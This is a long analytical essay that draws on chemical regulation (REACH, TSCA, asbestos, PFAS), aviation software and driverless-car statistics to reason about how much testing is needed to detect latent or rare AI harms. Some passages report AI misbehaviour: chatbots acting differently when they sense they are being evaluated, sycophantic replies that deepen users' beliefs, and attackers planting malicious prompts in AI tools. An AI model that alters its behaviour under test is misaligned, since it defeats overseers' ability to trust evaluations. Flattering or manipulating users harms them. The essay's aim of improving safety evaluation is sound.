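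In April 2026, the European Commission dropped its plan for a full revision of REACH. National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) explains that the Commission will amend the law's technical annexes instead, so it could still require more data on chemicals made or imported in small quantities. Compliance is a more immediate problem. The Council of the European Union's *REACH Regulation* (2026), a briefing note for ministers, reports that inspectors found one in three substances in imported mixtures lacked the required registration.

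### The United States: a 90-day review

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), a company must notify EPA at least 90 days before it starts making a new chemical. According to EPA, the company must submit the health and environmental data it already has and describe any other existing data it could reasonably find, but it does not have to produce a fixed minimum set of data. Before Congress reformed the law in 2016, the environmental group EDF reported that 67% of notices contained no test data and 85% contained no health data.

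EPA can demand new tests if it has too little information. It can also reason from chemicals with a similar structure, and *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished* describes the database of such comparisons that EPA built up. EPA's scientists would have liked more test data. In the *1989 TSCA Industry Seminar Questions and Answers*, EPA asked for a routine screen that included a 28-day animal study and two tests for genetic damage, which is close to what REACH now requires at ten tonnes. For chemicals that many people would encounter, it also wanted a study of effects on the unborn.

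Before 2016, EPA dropped about 80% of new chemicals from further review and let them go to market. It must now reach a decision on the risk of every one, without considering costs. EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* cover 2,267 completed notices from June 2016 to April 2025:

- EPA allowed 777 chemicals or new uses without restrictions.
- It allowed 1,001 with restrictions, in some cases while the company gathered more data.
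- It blocked 23, although a court later overturned nine of those orders.
- Companies withdrew the other 466, some of them perhaps because they expected a refusal.

EPA rarely refuses a chemical outright (about 1% of cases). When evidence is limited, it usually imposes restrictions, which work only if it correctly predicts how people will come into contact with the chemical.

GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found in 2023 that EPA typically met the 90-day limit less than 10% of the time. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports a backlog of 571 submissions on June 1, 2026, and only 13 findings in 2026 that a chemical or organism was unlikely to pose an unreasonable risk. Funding is also uncertain. Bergeson (2026) explains in *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* that Congress extended EPA's power to charge companies fees only until December 11,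 2026, and postponed changes to the law itself.

### Asbestos

Asbestos is a group of fibrous minerals that builders and manufacturers valued for resisting heat. Neither REACH registration nor the US review would have applied to it, because both exempt mined minerals that are not chemically changed. Imagining it as a new synthetic fibre is more instructive.

The cheaper REACH tests would probably have missed the danger of asbestos. It mostly gives negative results in the bacterial test for mutations, and animals that swallow it for 28 days show little harm. Asbestos does its damage when people inhale fibres that lodge in their lungs. Rats that breathe it for long enough develop scarring and tumours. World production reached almost five million tonnes a year in the 1970s, so large manufacturers would soon have reached REACH's top tonnage band. By then, a 90-day study would quite likely have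 shown scarring and given regulators grounds for a cancer study, provided the animals inhaled the fibres.

In the United States, the result would have depended mainly on whether the EPA already knew of a similar dangerous fibre. Reviewers who knew about asbestos would have recognised a similar fibre, but those reviewing the first such fibre would have had nothing to compare it with.

Asbestos diseases typically take 20 to 50 years to appear. Doctors could still identify the cause because one of these diseases, mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, is extremely rare in people who have not breathed asbestos. In 1960 Wagner, Sleggs and Marchand described 33 cases in South Africa and found probable asbestos exposure in all but one. Doctors linked diethylstilbestrol to harm in the same way, through a rare cancer. Asbestos also causes lung cancer, but those cases are much harder to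 pick out because smoking causes so many others.

Asbestos has been hard to eliminate even though it is known to cause disease. EPA banned most uses in 1989, but a federal appeals court overturned the ban in 1991. In 2024 EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type that US industry still imported. In November 2026 the court in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (Engelhardt, 2026) dismissed the challenges to that rule because none of the challengers had standing, the legal right to bring the case. It did not decide whether the ban was justified. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, points out that asbestos left over from earlier uses is still unregulated.

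Two months earlier, however, the same court had thrown out both EPA's rule on the solvent methylene chloride and the finding of risk behind it, according to Bergeson (2026) in *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners' Petition for Review*. Once a regulator has let a harmful product onto the market, removing it may take decades and several court cases.

### PFAS

PFAS are a family of thousands of synthetic chemicals with very strong carbon-fluorine bonds. Manufacturers use them in non-stick pans, waterproof clothing and firefighting foam. Many of them, or the products they break down into, persist in the environment for so long that people call them "forever chemicals".

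PFOA, one of the most studied PFAS, was in use by the 1950s, so it never went through the US review of new chemicals. When TSCA, the US law that created that review, took effect, EPA placed about 62,000 substances on a list of existing chemicals without first reviewing their safety. The tests required under REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, would have been better at revealing a problem. Those required at the lowest tonnage would have shown that PFOA does not readily break down, and the 28-day study required at ten tonnes a year would probably have shown enlarged livers in rats. But the manufacturer could still have registered and sold PFOA unless regulators imposed a separate restriction.

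The usual tenfold factor for differences between species would also have set the limit far too high. The amount of a chemical that builds up in the body is proportional to the daily dose and to the time the body takes to clear it. Male rats clear half their PFOA in about a week or less, while people take roughly two to four years, more than 100 times as long. At the same daily dose, a person would eventually carry over 100 times as much per kilogram. Assessors can avoid this error by comparing concentrations in the blood, but only if they know how long the chemical stays in people, which they cannot learn from short animal studies.

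PFOA has no signature disease like mesothelioma. A panel of epidemiologists, set up under a legal settlement, used data from about 69,000 people who lived near a DuPont plant in West Virginia. The panel found probable links between PFOA and six conditions, including high cholesterol, thyroid disease and kidney cancer. All six also occur in people with little exposure, so a doctor with one patient could not have made the connection. Harm B in the invented chatbot example poses the same problem because ten of every 12 crises would have happened anyway. Nearly all Americans now have some PFAS in their blood, so researchers have to compare people with more and less exposure instead of looking for an unexposed group.

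A replacement for PFOA did go through the US review. In 2009 EPA allowed DuPont to make the chemicals known as GenX on condition that it captured or destroyed 99% of the releases from the new process. Researchers later found GenX in North Carolina's Cape Fear River, which supplies drinking water to Wilmington. Much of it was an unwanted by-product of another process at the same plant, and the 2009 conditions did not cover that process. EPA had recognised the danger and required a strong safeguard, but had not anticipated this route of exposure.

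Regulators are still catching up with PFAS. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs EPA Forever Chemicals Rules* reports that a US appeals court upheld EPA's decision to list the two most common PFAS as hazardous under the law on contaminated sites. The listing helps with cleanup, but when a chemical hardly breaks down, cleaning up pollution is far harder than preventing it. In Europe, Linklaters' *Simplification of EU Chemicals Regulation* describes a proposed restriction on all PFAS that was still under evaluation in 2025. The abandoned revision of REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, could have required registration of polymers, which include the PFAS coating on non-stick pans.

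### What AI developers could borrow

REACH's most useful idea for AI is that a company should have to provide more evidence as more people come into contact with its product. A developer might need a month of data before a capability reaches a million users, and a year before it reaches 50 million. The scheme assumes that exposure grows slowly enough for studies to keep up. A chemical company usually has to build a plant before it can sell 1,000 tonnes, but a software update could give memory to all 100 million users of the invented chatbot in a day. The developer would therefore have to provide the evidence before expanding access, and a promise to do the studies later would give little protection. For Harm B, the thresholds would also be better based on how many people have used the feature for three months, six months or a year.

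High-dose testing could help with Harm A. Suppose testers find difficult prompts that make the dangerous reply 10,000 times more likely, raising its rate from one in 10 million conversations to one in 1,000. They would then have a 95% chance of seeing it within 3,000 independent conversations. They would know that the harm exists, but to estimate how often ordinary users will encounter it, they would also need to know how much the prompts raised the rate. Toxicologists face the same problem when they extrapolate down from the highest dose.

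For Harm B, a high dose would mean several hours of use a day. Researchers can run dose-response trials of chatbots with volunteers, which toxicologists mostly cannot do with industrial chemicals. But such a trial can replace a longer one only if heavy use makes the harm appear sooner. If a crisis develops through six months of gradual changes in someone's friendships and habits, doubling the daily hours may not make it appear in three months. Very heavy use could also cause other harms, such as lost sleep, from which researchers could learn little about ordinary users.

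Developers already reason from similar products when they treat a new model as a modest change from the last one. This can be unreliable, as it is with chemicals. Benzene causes leukaemia, but toluene, which has the same ring of carbon atoms with one small group attached, is not known to. The comparison is useful only when the two products share whatever causes the harm. Records from the chatbot before it had memory would be little help in predicting Harm B, because memory is the cause. A competitor's chatbot that had offered memory for two years would be a much better guide, if the competitor had followed its users and was willing to share the results.

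## Sorting AI harms by latency, detectability and attribution

Like a toxicologist at the hazard-identification step, an AI developer can start by listing the plausible harms of a new capability. The developer can then rate each one by incidence, latency, detectability and attribution. These ratings largely determine which studies are worth running. For example, more test conversations or a longer study will not help much if nobody notices the harm when it happens.

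Published catalogues can supply candidates for the list, although they mostly sort risks for other purposes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sorts them into misuse, malfunction and systemic risk. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) reviews schemes that sort by type of harm, such as misinformation, or by cause, such as whether a person or an AI system was responsible. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated risks by severity and by the likelihood of catastrophe. They gave dangerous capabilities and false information almost the same average severity (3.49 and 3.44 out of 5), but put the chance of catastrophic harm at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 12.8% for false information.

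Ratings like these help a company decide how much to spend on a risk, but they don't help much in choosing a test. For example, a wrong drug dose and a slight bias against some job applicants are both malfunctions, but a pharmacist can spot the wrong dose in a single reply, while the bias may be visible only across thousands of decisions.

Doctors already sort drug reactions partly by timing. *Adverse Drug Reaction Trajectories in Older Adults* (Lauretani, Testa and colleagues, 2026) describes a common scheme that has separate types for cumulative reactions, delayed reactions and reactions to stopping treatment. *Prometheus Unbound* (Klinke and Renn, 1999) proposed eight criteria for technological and environmental risks, including delay, geographic spread and reversibility. Its "Cassandra" class covers likely and serious damage that arrives late, such as climate change. The delay creates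 a false impression of safety and gives people an excuse to wait for a remedy. None of the eight criteria directly covers whether anyone would notice the damage or could trace its cause, and with AI these are often the main problems.

### Six harms on the four scales

The positions in this table are rough judgements, and a different product could move them.

| Harm | Incidence | Latency | Detectability | Attribution | Evidence needed |
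|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Rare per user, but attackers try to raise it | Hours to months | Mixed, since victims may miss a quiet theft | Hard without the attacker's conversation logs | Expert attempts at misuse, then monitoring |
| Dangerous answer | Rare per conversation | Minutes to days | Good if someone reads the log | Often possible in a single case | Many varied test conversations |
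| Emotional dependence | Uncertain, and uneven between users | Weeks to months | Poor, since the user may enjoy it | Hard, since loneliness may have come first | Trials that track sleep, work and friendships |
| Loss of professional skill | Unknown, possibly common in heavy users | Months to years | Poor while the AI is available | Needs a comparison group | Repeated tests of unaided work |
| Biased decisions | Possibly common in some groups | None for one decision, years for the total effect | Poor for the person who loses out | Rarely possible in one case, easier across many | Comparison of decisions between groups |
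| Slow institutional change | Few institutions to count | Years | Poor, with no single event to notice | Very hard | Comparison of places that adopt AI at different times |

Dangerous answers are the easiest of these harms to investigate. In *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), Williams and Scurrell report that in 2021 a voice assistant told a ten-year-old to touch a coin to a live plug. Anyone who heard the reply could recognise the danger and name the product.

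Emotional dependence is harder to measure because heavy use alone does not establish it. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers and companion chatbots, defines dependence by what becomes less important to the user than the chatbot. One user described giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. A company could not learn about the missed sleep by counting that user's sessions.

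There is less evidence on skill loss. Research has shown that adults hand mental work over to technology, but Williams and Scurrell say this research does not yet cover people who are still learning the skill they hand over. They treat the harm to learners as a hypothesis.

Bias can go unreported because a rejected applicant sees only their own result. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, point out that incident-reporting systems depend on people recognising that something has harmed them. Testers can submit the same application twice, changing only the applicant's name or group, but a careless swap may create an implausible applicant. Testers also need to examine real decisions, including what staff do with the AI's advice.

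Such a list contains only harms that somebody has thought of. Incident records help. Stanford's AI Index counted 362 documented incidents in 2025, up from 149 in 2023. But Williams and Scurrell warn that such records over-represent severe cases from large organisations in rich Western countries. A harm may be missing from the records because nobody is monitoring it.

### Why AI is harder to assess than a drug

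*Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research*, a 2026 workshop paper, says the main limit on comparing AI systems with drugs is that a drug's composition is stable, while retraining and software updates change an AI system after its evaluation. Drug companies in the EU and the UK need approval before making a major change to a licensed medicine, as *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) explains. According to the University of Cambridge, Amy Orben and J. Nathan Matias warned in *Science* that digital products change daily or weekly, so a study may be out of date before it is finished. If a harm takes two years to appear and the company replaces its model every six months, the people harmed will have used four models.

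*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports of mental-health harm collected by a support group. Most of the harms with a reported start date began between April and September 2025. In April 2025, OpenAI introduced memory across conversations and acknowledged that an update had made its GPT-4o model excessively agreeable. The number of users was also growing. These are all possible explanations for the timing, and the dates alone are not enough to separate them.

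Copies of a model also make the same mistakes. Suppose ten lenders each wrongly reject 10% of sound applicants, and their errors are independent. A sound applicant who tries all ten has a one in 10 billion chance of being rejected by all of them. If all ten use the same model, and it always misjudges the same people, the chance is 10%. Every pill of a drug is the same, but a drug treats a few conditions, whereas one model may influence decisions about a person's job, home and education. Raman and colleagues want companies to disclose who uses which model, so that auditors can look for these shared mistakes.

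Some people try to make AI systems cause harm, and they learn from failure. The security firm CrowdStrike found that attackers had inserted malicious prompts into AI tools at more than 90 organisations in 2025. The rule of three assumes that the harm's rate stays the same after the test, so a clean result gives no limit on the success rate of an attack that someone invents a month later.

Other effects reach people who never use the product. Sycophantic chatbots, which agree with their users too readily, can make people surer that they were right in a quarrel and less willing to settle it. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco et al., 2026) counts the other person in the quarrel among those harmed. A trial that follows only users would miss the harm to that person.

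Social media researchers have measured how large such indirect effects can be. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Facebook let users share that they had voted and see how many others had. It produced about 60,000 extra votes among users who saw the feature and 280,000 among their friends. A study of the direct effect alone would have found less than a fifth of the total. If some of those friends are in the comparison group, the two groups also become more alike, so the feature seems to have less effect than it does.

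Comparison groups may be hard to find. In a 2025 survey, 72% of American teenagers aged 13 to 17 had used an AI companion, and the rest may differ from them in many ways. Social media researchers often respond by asking users to stop for a few weeks. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to judging a language app by asking long-term learners to take a week off. The learners would forget very little, even if the app had taught them a lot. Similarly, if a year of chatbot use has made someone lose their friends, a month without the chatbot probably won't bring them back.

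Many of the suspected harms are also common for other reasons. In an EU survey that Ifländer and colleagues cite, 35% of people felt lonely at least some of the time, so a lonely chatbot user may have been lonely before they started using the chatbot.

PFAS pose several of the same problems as AI models, but AI models change every few months, and people search for ways around their safeguards.

### What is easier

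AI testers can put identical copies of a model through the same conversation many times, half with memory and half without, and attribute any consistent difference in the replies to memory. Drug researchers have no close equivalent, because they can never observe the same patient both with and without the drug. These AI tests are easy enough to repeat after every update, which partly makes up for how quickly models change. Testers still need to study people, because a simulated user's distressed messages are not evidence that a real person would become distressed.

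Conversations also leave a record, so a company that finds one dangerous reply can search old logs for similar ones, whereas a drug regulator depends on doctors to report other cases. But logs seldom show what the user did next, and searching them for signs of distress raises privacy problems.

A company can withdraw a hosted model, which runs on computers it controls, from every user almost at once, which builders cannot do with asbestos already in walls. But if the company releases the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone with a copy can keep using it, and the company has no access to logs of how those copies are used. A long latency is therefore a stronger reason for caution with released weights than with a hosted model.

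Even when a model is hosted, taking it offline does not undo harm that has already happened, and may cause more. Patients can suffer withdrawal symptoms when they stop taking certain sedatives, and a company should likewise consider what abruptly removing a companion chatbot might do to users who depend on it.

### Harm from acceptable answers

A company can approve every reply its chatbot gives in testing and still release a harmful product. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a hypothetical person who repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules. But over many sessions, the assistant learns which explanations the person accepts and keeps offering them, until the person finds it hard to consider any others.

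Their "Trajectory Neglect Thesis" is that safety work underestimates such harms because it concentrates on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. They give three reasons:

- *Salience.* People can easily picture a catastrophe, and a tester can copy a dangerous answer and show it to a colleague. A gradual loss of independent judgement leaves nothing so clear to inspect.
- *Attribution.* Users bring their own beliefs and troubles to a conversation. If someone becomes isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may be a cause of the isolation, a response to it, or both.
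- *Measurement.* Testers can score a reply against a fixed rule. To measure a change in a person, they must choose an outcome, a starting point and a length of follow-up, and an average can still hide a group that is doing badly.

The paper makes a strong case that tests of single replies cannot establish that long-term use is safe. Its claim that some types of harm are neglected is weaker, because it does not measure how much money or attention each type receives. Other sources give that claim some support. Raman and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI prioritizes serious incidents over the combined effect of many biased outputs, and OpenAI's governance framework also concentrates on catastrophes.

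Li and colleagues do not rank accumulating harms above existential threats, and they use social media research as a guide to what to measure, without assuming that chatbots have the same effects. They also accept that a change in a user may be an improvement. In one study, people felt less lonely just after using an AI companion. They argue that the evidence should match the product, in reply to the objection that long studies are expensive and would delay useful products. A tool for one isolated task needs less evidence than a permanent personal adviser, and companies can try reversible safeguards while they wait for better data.

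*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) applies the idea of accumulation to whole societies. An existential risk is one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. On the "decisive" view, the danger is an abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system turning against people. On the "accumulative" view, smaller disruptions gradually weaken economies and political institutions until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares these disruptions to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor.

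The paper illustrates the process with a scenario set in 2040, in which manipulation, insecure household devices, surveillance and mass unemployment make one another worse. The scenario makes the route to collapse easier to understand but does not show how likely it is, and Kasirzadeh does not explain how to identify the critical thresholds. Accumulation is also hard to evaluate before release, because a developer can test one model for a decisive danger, such as the ability to design a weapon, but cannot test for harm that builds up across hundreds of companies' products, just as a safety file for one chemical cannot cover the mixture in a river. A government or research institute would have to track the combined harm.

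### Users who are not typical adults

A harm's incidence also depends on who is using the product. Williams and Scurrell argue that developers test their systems as if every user were a cognitively typical adult. They propose five factors that affect how easily an AI system's behaviour leads to injury:

- how well the person understands what the system is and where it fails
- how easily they can stop using it
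- whether they are still learning, or trying to keep, a skill that they hand over to it
- how much they can commit on its advice, such as money or a legal decision
- how likely it is to replace human contact

Four of the five factors are a greater concern after age 65 than at any other stage of life, yet most existing protections are for children. Working-age adults are at risk mainly because of their authority. An invented fact does little damage in a child's homework, but lawyers have put invented precedents into court filings. Williams and Scurrell present the factors as hypotheses that still need testing in people who use AI.

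*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) found that the same reply can be safe for one person and unsafe for another. The study collected answers to health and finance questions from three leading models, and another AI model scored each answer twice, first without information about the user and then with a profile. For highly vulnerable users, such as people with both health and money problems, the average score fell from 5 out of 7 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when the profile was included. Adding details that users said they would probably disclose did not fully close the gap. The study had not formally checked the scores against human experts, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

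Drug trials have a similar weakness. Lauretani and colleagues write that trials often exclude or under-represent older people, who are about twice as likely as younger adults to suffer an adverse drug event and seven times as likely to need hospital treatment.

Studying the right group can also make a harm easier to find. Suppose the two extra crises per 10,000 users in Harm B all happen to a vulnerable 5% of users. That group's yearly rate would rise by 40 per 10,000, from, say, 10 to 50. A study of these users alone would then need far fewer people than a study of everyone, but it is hard to know which 5% to study.

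### From a vague worry to a testable claim

A sceptic could reasonably object that accumulative harm is too vague to test, since almost any later misfortune would seem to confirm it. This is a fair criticism of a claim like "chatbots make people dependent". A testable claim names an outcome, a population, a mechanism and a time span. For the invented memory feature, it might read:

*Among adults who use the chatbot every week, persistent memory increases hospital treatment for mental-health crises between the sixth and twelfth months, because the chatbot keeps reinforcing beliefs that the user expressed earlier.*

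Researchers who write this prediction down in advance cannot switch to a different harm afterwards, and they know whom to follow and for how long. They can test the proposed mechanism in a second experiment by letting the chatbot remember practical details but not the user's beliefs. If just as many people have crises, the proposed mechanism is probably wrong.

The objection is stronger against claims about institutions. The claim "AI weakens the courts" becomes more precise if the outcome measured is the share of rulings overturned on appeal. But there are few court systems to compare, and they differ in many other ways.

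Harm A needs no such work, because the log connects the dangerous reply to the chatbot. The main difficulty is that Harm A is rare, so the company should spend its money on larger and more varied tests and on forecasting rare failures.

Harm B is difficult on all four scales. It starts late, and memory causes only one in six of the crises among its long-term users. The company may not learn of a crisis from the user. In the reports that Morrin and colleagues studied, relatives and other observers mentioned a loss of insight (the person not recognising their own illness) 38 percentage points more often than the affected people did. The cases that observers reported may have been more severe, but a questionnaire sent only to users could miss some of the worst. With users' consent, the company could also ask relatives or check hospital records.

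These reports are a good reason to put Harm B on the list, but they cannot be used to estimate its incidence because they came from people who chose to contact a support group. They also do not establish its latency. The median length of chatbot use was 12 months, but only 64 people gave a figure, and that time may include use after the first symptoms. Measuring either incidence or latency would require a long study in which the company randomly assigns which users get memory.

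## How much testing a rare harm requires

Before a company can work out how many conversations to test for a rare, immediate harm such as Harm A, it has to decide what rate of that harm it would accept. That number of conversations may be impractically large. Even if the company can test that many, finding no harm may be much weaker evidence of safety than one would expect from the number tested.

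### Setting a tolerable rate

A company can start from the number of injuries it would accept in a year and work backwards. It needs an estimate of exposure and an estimate of severity, which here means the chance that a dangerous reply leads to a serious injury:

tolerable rate = accepted injuries per year / (conversations per year × chance of injury per dangerous reply)

The invented chatbot holds 26 billion conversations a year. Suppose that one dangerous reply in 100 leads to a serious injury, and that the company would accept at most ten such injuries a year (these two figures are also invented). The tolerable rate is then

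10 / (26 billion × 1/100) = 1 in 26 million conversations

By the rule of three, the company needs about 78 million clean conversations to show that the chatbot meets this standard. If every dangerous reply led to an injury, the tolerable rate would be one in 2.6 billion. The company would then need 7.8 billion clean conversations, more than the public holds in 15 weeks.

The company cannot use statistics to decide whether ten injuries is an acceptable number. A limit on the total alone also works poorly for a small product. With only 100,000 users, a limit of ten injuries would allow one dangerous reply in 26,000 conversations, and each user's yearly risk of injury would be one in 10,000 instead of one in 10 million. A company therefore needs to limit the risk to each user as well as the total.

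Harm A, at one in 10 million, is 2.6 times as frequent as this company would accept. A test of 30 million conversations would very probably contain at least one case:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^30,000,000 ≈ 95%

The public would hold that many conversations in about ten hours.

A test that allows no dangerous replies can fail a good product. A chatbot that gives a dangerous reply once in 78 million conversations is three times safer than the standard requires, but it would still have a 63% chance of failing the 78-million-conversation test. The company can lower the chance of failing such a chatbot by running a larger test and allowing a few dangerous replies. If it allows one, it needs about 123 million conversations, and if it allows two, about 164 million. It should set the number allowed in advance, as Merck did for its rotavirus trial, because otherwise it could keep extending the test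 until the result looked acceptable.

### The limits of failure-free testing

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before AI companies did. Software that controls an aircraft may need a failure probability between one in 10 million and one in a billion for a flight of one to ten hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how much testing it would take to confirm such figures. If the chance of failure is one in a billion over ten hours, the average time to a failure is about 10 billion hours. Ten copies running in parallel would take about 114,000 years on average to produce one failure, and 10,000 copies would take about 114 years.

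They also examined a shortcut in which programmers fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input was 98% after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Chatbots are much easier to test than flight controls. A flight controller handles about ten inputs a second, so a test has to cover about 36,000 inputs for each hour of flight. Butler and Finelli acknowledged that testers could confirm very low failure rates in a slow system if they could run it much faster than in real use. In their example, a system that receives one input a month, with each test taking a tenth of a second, would need only 16 days of testing. A chatbot user may spread a conversation over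 an afternoon, but a simulated user can answer at once and the company can run thousands of copies, so the main limit on testing thirty million conversations is money.

Rare harms take longer to test for when each task is long. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated a model as a chatbot answering a user's question, but an AI agent may work on a task for an hour. Thirty million hour-long tasks would take one copy about 3,400 years, and 10,000 copies working in parallel about four months.

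Adding a second safeguard could spare a company a huge test if the safeguard and the model fail independently. Suppose a model gives a dangerous reply once in 10,000 conversations, and a filter misses one dangerous reply in 1,000. If the failures are independent, a dangerous reply reaches the user in only one conversation in 10 million, and the company could check each part with a fairly small test. Aircraft designers used similar reasoning when they ran several separately written programs together. But Butler and Finelli argued that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low failure rates. With a chatbot, a request in an unusual dialect might defeat both the model and the filter. If the filter misses one in ten of the model's dangerous replies, 5,000 a week will reach users of the invented chatbot instead of 50.

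Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a clean record says about future use. If testers begin with no idea of the failure rate and treat every rate as equally plausible, then after n clean trials the chance that the next m are also clean is about

n / (n + m)

After 30 million clean conversations, the chance that the next 30 million are clean is one half. For the first full week of public use, with 500 million conversations, it is 30/530, or about 6%. The starting assumption behind these figures may be too pessimistic for a chatbot whose earlier versions rarely failed, but the company would need strong evidence of another kind to justify much more confidence. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that demonstrating very high reliability is often harder than achieving it.

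### Driverless cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, applied the same arithmetic to driverless cars. In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no more deadly, a developer would need to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

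Showing that driverless cars are safer takes far more driving. If H is the human death rate and λ the lower rate of the driverless cars, the required number of miles is

n = λ × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ)]²

The value 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly declaring the cars safer to 5%, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. Detecting a 20% improvement would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet. Detecting a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles, because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the two rates. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before cars went on sale. They recommended other kinds of testing, pilot schemes and rules that regulators could revise as evidence arrived.

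Ten years later, the driverless taxi company Waymo has almost reached the smallest of these distances. It had logged 271 million driverless miles by September 2026, according to Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026). Waymo counted 841 fewer injury crashes than it would expect from human drivers, a reduction of 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). Those figures imply roughly 185 injury crashes instead of about 1,030. Waymo puts the reduction in serious crashes at 95%, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026).

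An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety supports the same conclusion. It covered about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The comparison is complicated because crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers, as Hughes (2026) points out in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*.

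The evidence on injuries is now strong, but Waymo's cars haven't driven enough miles to show whether they also reduce deaths. At the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used, about three deaths would be expected in 271 million miles. Even zero deaths over that distance would only just support the claim that Waymo's cars are no worse than human drivers, and a single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Injury crashes can stand in for deaths, but the two rates might not fall by the same amount.

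All these calculations also assume that the cars and their use stay the same, a point Strigini made in a mailing-list discussion that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Waymo has changed its software and entered new cities while accumulating its miles, so its total mileage comes from a series of related systems. An AI company faces the same problem when it finds a dangerous reply during testing and retrains the model. The conversations it tested before retraining are weaker evidence about the new version.

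### When a large test counts for less

Many test conversations are close copies of one another. Suppose a company writes 30,000 scenarios and rewords each one 1,000 times to get 30 million conversations. Survey statisticians have a rough correction for groups of similar observations:

effective number = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the number of conversations in each group, and ρ measures how similar their results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 1, the 30 million conversations count as only 30,000 independent ones, and a clean result gives a limit of one in 10,000. Even if ρ is only 0.01, they count as about 2.7 million.

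Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, guidance for researchers who apply for its grants, recommends at least 1,000 distinct items for simple tests and at least 100 for complex ones with several turns. These are reasonable minimums for common faults, but finding no failures in 1,000 items shows only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%. Anthropic also suggests running each item several times and averaging the scores. Repeated runs make the score for those items more reliable but don't test any new situations.

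Test conversations can also differ from real ones. Suppose Harm A occurs only in conversations about mixing medicines, which make up 1% of real use, and affects one in 100,000 of those conversations. If only 0.1% of test conversations are about mixing medicines, the chance that 30 million test conversations will include a dangerous reply falls from 95% to 26%. Testers who suspected this topic could include more of it and then adjust the result to match its share of real use. They can also replay real conversations to find out what users ask about.

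A mismatch between a test and real use may be less obvious than a missing topic. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) compares AI evaluations with laboratory experiments, whose results may not hold under other conditions. In her example, a model's ability to find errors inserted into a published laboratory protocol is not direct evidence that it can help a user work out why a real experiment failed. Similarly, a chatbot's good advice to a simulated user who describes their symptoms clearly is weak evidence about its advice to someone who is frightened and leaves out important facts.

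Some models behave differently when they see signs of being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's audits of its model Claude Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal activity linked signs of test awareness to a concrete choice the model made. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema criticises Anthropic for publishing little about how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. If it makes the model more careful, a clean test will make the model look safer than it is in real use. METR (2026) raised a similar concern about Claude Opus 4.6, and its reviewers also found some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's own assessment had missed.

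Calculations based on random sampling are poorly suited to deliberate attacks, because attackers search for rare failures and share what works. Suppose someone finds a prompt that produces the dangerous reply half the time, and 2,000 people each try it once a week. They will get 1,000 dangerous replies a week, 20 times as many as ordinary users get from Harm A. A test that found no dangerous replies in 30 million ordinary conversations could be accurate about ordinary use and still give no warning of this attack.

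### Errors by the grader

Nobody can read 30 million conversations, so companies use another AI model, called a grader, to look for dangerous replies. Suppose the grader wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000:

30,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 3,000 false flags

The test contains about three real cases of Harm A. Even if the grader catches all three, only about one flag in 1,000 is correct. At five minutes per flagged conversation, reviewing them all takes 250 hours. That is feasible, but reviewers have to stay alert through about 1,000 false alarms for every real case.

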